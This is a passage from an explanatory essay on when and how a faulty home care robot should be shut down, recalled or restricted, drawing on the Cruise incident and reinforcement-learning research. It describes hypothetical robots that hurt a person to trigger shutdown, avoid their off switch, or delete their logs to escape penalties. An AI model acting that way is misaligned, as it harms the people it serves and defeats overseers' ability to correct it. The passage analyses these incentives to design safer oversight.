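Even a correct shutdown does little to prevent further violations if the fault is in the policy, because every robot of the same model has that policy. If the manufacturer sends the mother the same model as a replacement, it will have the same fault. If 10,000 homes have the robot, the rates above imply about 730 true violations a year, or two a day, and deactivating each robot that violates the rule leaves the others as dangerous as before.

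Cruise had this problem with its cars. It kept the rest of the fleet running after the crash, and its chief executive called the event an "extremely rare" edge case. Koopman thought the company should have stopped operations while it investigated. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and two days later the company paused its driverless cars everywhere. By then it had estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could occur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. It recalled the software in all 950 vehicles and wrote an update that it said would have kept the car where it was.

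A recall like this corrects the fault in every vehicle, which shutting down a single vehicle can't do. But stopping every home robot at once could leave thousands of people unable to get out of their chairs. The manufacturer can usually disable just the dangerous task, such as serving hot drinks, until it has a fix. If the cause is a worn gripper, it makes more sense to stop that one robot and inspect others of the same age.

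### Keeping the evidence

Shutting down a robot can also erase the evidence of why it acted. In Asimov's *The Naked Sun*, a robot is present at the murder, but the experience ruins its brain, so it can't give the detective a useful account. Cutting power to a real robot may erase whatever it hasn't saved, including its predictions and the alternatives it was comparing.

This is easy to prevent. The recorder can have its own battery, and the manufacturer can store a copy of the policy before changing anything. Koopman found no sign that Cruise had a methodical way of preserving evidence beyond downloading the car's data.

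The recorder should also keep running after the robot stops. The first two videos the Cruise car sent to its remote staff, 3 and 14 seconds long, showed the collision but not the dragging. Cruise then left the dragging out of two reports to NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, which later imposed a consent order on the company. A home robot's recorder should save the period before an injury and at least several minutes after it.

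### Shutdown as a penalty in training

The shutdown clause can also work as a punishment that deters a robot from hurting people, as a manufacturer might hope, but only during training or if the robot plans ahead using a model that includes the possibility of shutdown. Without such planning, the threat of shutdown has no effect on a policy that has stopped learning.

In training, shutdown ends the attempt and the robot collects no more reward, which amounts to a score of 0 from then on. Whether this is a punishment depends on what the robot would otherwise have earned. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved this in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* for an idealised agent that knows how its environment works. The agent avoids any action that is certain to end its existence if its rewards are never negative, but takes such an action whenever it can if they are always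 negative. Subtracting 1 from rewards that lie between 0 and 1 is therefore enough to reverse its behaviour.

The robot in the doorway lost 1 point per second, so the detour scored −20 and pushing the mother aside scored −5. If hurting her shut the robot down immediately, and it could kick her after one second, kicking her would score −1, which is better than either. The robot would then be hurting her in order to be shut down, so the penalty would cause the kind of harm that the rule forbids.

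Programmers have run into this problem in much simpler settings. In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019), a simulated pendulum that was accumulating penalties could do well by tipping over, because that ended the attempt and stopped the penalties. The paper describes two remedies, an extra penalty for ending early and an "alive bonus" for every step the agent keeps going. *DERAIL* (2020) offers a quick check for a bias towards ending early. It uses two small tasks that can end early, one with a reward of +1 per step and the other with −1. A learning program with this bias does well on the −1 task and badly on the +1 task.

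Researchers have also worked out how large the penalty has to be. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, found that the smallest sufficient penalty for reaching an unsafe end is generally

(highest reward − lowest reward) × D / C

D is the longest average time any policy takes to finish. C measures how much the robot's choices affect whether it finishes safely, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. In the doorway, rewards run from −1 to 0. If no route takes longer than 20 seconds and the robot has full control (C = 1), the penalty has to exceed 20. If a slippery floor reduces C to 0.5, the penalty has to exceed 40. A much larger penalty would also work, but the robot would take longer to learn.

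The formula assumes that the robot receives the penalty every time it pushes. If the monitor detected only one push in ten, and imposed the penalty after the robot had reached the kitchen, the penalty would have to exceed 150 points to outweigh the 15 points that pushing saves.

Harm may also become unavoidable some time before it happens, as when the robot is moving too fast to stop. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, dealt with this by charging a cost, K, at every step after a violation. In a world without chance events, the best policy always acts safely if

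K > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards per step, γ is how much a reward keeps of its value when it comes one step later, and H is the greatest number of steps between the point of no return and the harm. With γ = 0.99 and H = 10, a robot that earns between 0 and 1 per step needs a K above 0.11. A robot that earns between −1 and 0 needs a K above 1.11, because stopping has to be worse than the losses it escapes.

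Ending the attempt at the first violation can train a robot effectively if the final reward is low enough. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) proved that the best policy is then the same as in the constrained problem. But the robot experiences fewer situations. If every spill ends the attempt, it never practises what to do after a spill, such as putting the cup down and calling for help.

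*CaT* (2024), a method for training legged robots, therefore makes the chance of termination proportional to the severity of the violation. Suppose the worst recent grip was 80 newtons over the limit and the designer has set the maximum chance at 50%. A grip 8 newtons over the limit then has a 5% chance of ending the robot's future rewards, so the robot can usually continue and learn to loosen its grip.

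*Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) uses the same method to train a system that catches tumbling objects. The method penalises a hard impact when it happens, and gentle behaviour at other times can't offset the penalty, although it could under an average cost limit.

All of these penalties can work in a simulator. Deactivating the mother's robot adds nothing to them unless the manufacturer uses the incident to train the next version.

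### Whether a robot would let someone switch it off

A penalty large enough to deter a robot also gives it a reason to avoid the penalty in ways other than obeying the rule. A robot that plans ahead and loses thousands of points when it is shut down gains by staying out of the daughter's reach or deleting its log.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would have no reason to disable its off switch. In the game, the robot is trying to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

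Suppose the robot is considering helping the mother up. It estimates an 80% chance that this would be worth 10 points to her and a 20% chance that it would be worth −30, perhaps because she feels dizzy and hasn't mentioned it. The mother knows which of the two values is correct.

| The robot's choice | If helping is good for her | If helping is bad for her | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps without asking | 10 | −30 | 2 |
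| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proposes it and waits | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Waiting is best, because she will stop the robot only when its help would hurt her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other choices, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its action could turn out either good or bad. The advantage of waiting over the next-best choice is the smaller of two averages, the good the action might do (0.8 × 10 = 8) and the harm it might do (0.2 × 30 = 6), so here it is 6 points.

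But the mother may decide wrongly. If she does so with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 14e, which is better than acting only if e is below about 43%. This threshold is much lower for a more confident robot. If the robot puts the chance that helping is good for her at 99%, ignoring her switch gives a better expected result once she is wrong more than about 3% of the time.

When the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve, the general condition for waiting is

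σ² × (average responsiveness) > |μ| × (chance that she overrules the robot)

μ is the robot's average estimate of the action's value, and σ² is the variance, which measures how uncertain the robot is about that value. Responsiveness is how much more likely she is to let the robot go ahead when the action is slightly better for her. A robot therefore has more reason to accept shutdown if it is unsure what she wants and her decisions reflect what is good for her.

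Later work has extended the result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of belief and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person's reasoning is limited, only an uncertain robot will leave its switch alone.

Some people shouldn't have the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler in a driverless car on the way to preschool, and add that this reason for withholding the switch clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. The mother should therefore have a switch even if she can hardly walk. If she has dementia, the robot might still have to stop whenever she asks but need someone else's approval to restart.

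Uncertainty also makes a robot less useful. A robot that is unsure about everything will keep asking its owner whether she really wants her tea, and the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

The game is a much stronger argument for a switch that a person controls than for automatic deactivation. The robot accepts the mother's decision because her decision carries information about what is good for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with a random event, such as lightning, which carries no such information. A shutdown by a monitor that is wrong 100 times out of 101 is closer to the random event. The game also gives the robot no reason to switch itself off, since waiting for the mother to decide is at least as good. A rule that relies on the robot to switch itself off therefore needs some other mechanism.

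Manufacturers can't assume that a learned policy will behave like the robot in the game, so the switch should work whatever the policy does. In a 2026 column for Mint, Mala Bhargava described a humanoid that lost its remote connection during a demonstration in Beijing, collapsed on its back and kept jerking. Staff had to pin it down to switch it off. Bhargava wants a physical switch that cuts the power to a robot's movement and doesn't depend on Wi-Fi. That would have worked well in Beijing, but if a robot were lifting a person, cutting the power would drop them. A home robot's switch could instead trigger a simple, separate controller that lowers the person within a few seconds and then cuts the power.

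### Choosing a remedy

The best remedy also depends on how much information is available at the time. In the first second, the robot may have detected only that it touched someone too hard, which is enough to justify a controlled stop. Within a minute, a person can look at the scene and decide whether the robot should move to a safe state. Finding out why the robot touched the person too hard may take weeks.

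During those weeks, the robot can operate with restrictions. It might stop serving hot drinks and lifting the mother but still carry her post and call for help if she falls. This is less safe than switching the robot off, so it should be allowed only if the remaining tasks don't involve the suspected fault. If nobody can tell which tasks the fault affects, the robot should stay parked with its alarm working, and the manufacturer should pay for a human carer.

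Human review is slower than an automatic decision but can consider what the sensors missed. The reviewer who allows the robot to restart needs to see the recording and, if possible, speak to the mother. An independent investigator should decide whether to deactivate the robot permanently, because the manufacturer may want to protect its reputation by keeping the robot running or by scrapping it quickly.

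Correction is usually the most useful remedy once the cause is known. Deactivation makes sense if the manufacturer can't find the cause or can't show that its correction works, but not after an ordinary accident. At the scald rate in the earlier example, about half of all robots would scald somebody within a year, so deactivating every robot that did would remove half of them, even though they were no worse than the others. Whatever the investigator finds, the mother should decide whether to take the robot back. If she refuses, the manufacturer should collect it and refund her.

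For the home robot, the shutdown clause might read:

> If you may be hurting someone, stop in the way that is safest for them and call a person. Do not resume the task until a person has checked. Keep the alarm and the recorder working. Only an independent investigator may order permanent deactivation.

The remedies for different events could then be:

| Event | Immediately | During the investigation | Once the cause is known |
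|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Pause until somebody checks | No restriction | Improve the monitor if alarms are frequent |
| Accident within the published risk limits | Controlled stop and call for help | No hot drinks or lifting, whichever was involved | Treat and compensate the person; reduce the risk if possible |
| Injury from a worn or broken part | Controlled stop and call for help | Park that robot | Repair it and inspect others of the same age |
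| Reckless act by the policy | Controlled stop and call for help | Disable the task in every robot with that policy | Correct and retest the whole model line |
| Intentional harm by the policy | End the contact, move to a safe state and call for help | Park that robot; stop the others from touching people or carrying anything dangerous | Recall the model line; deactivate it permanently if no correction passes the tests |
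| Harm that a person ordered or programmed | End the contact and refuse further orders from that person | Block remote access and preserve the log | Close the loophole in every robot and hold the person responsible |
| Cause still unknown | Safe state and call for help | Park that robot with its alarm working | Return it only if an independent investigator agrees |
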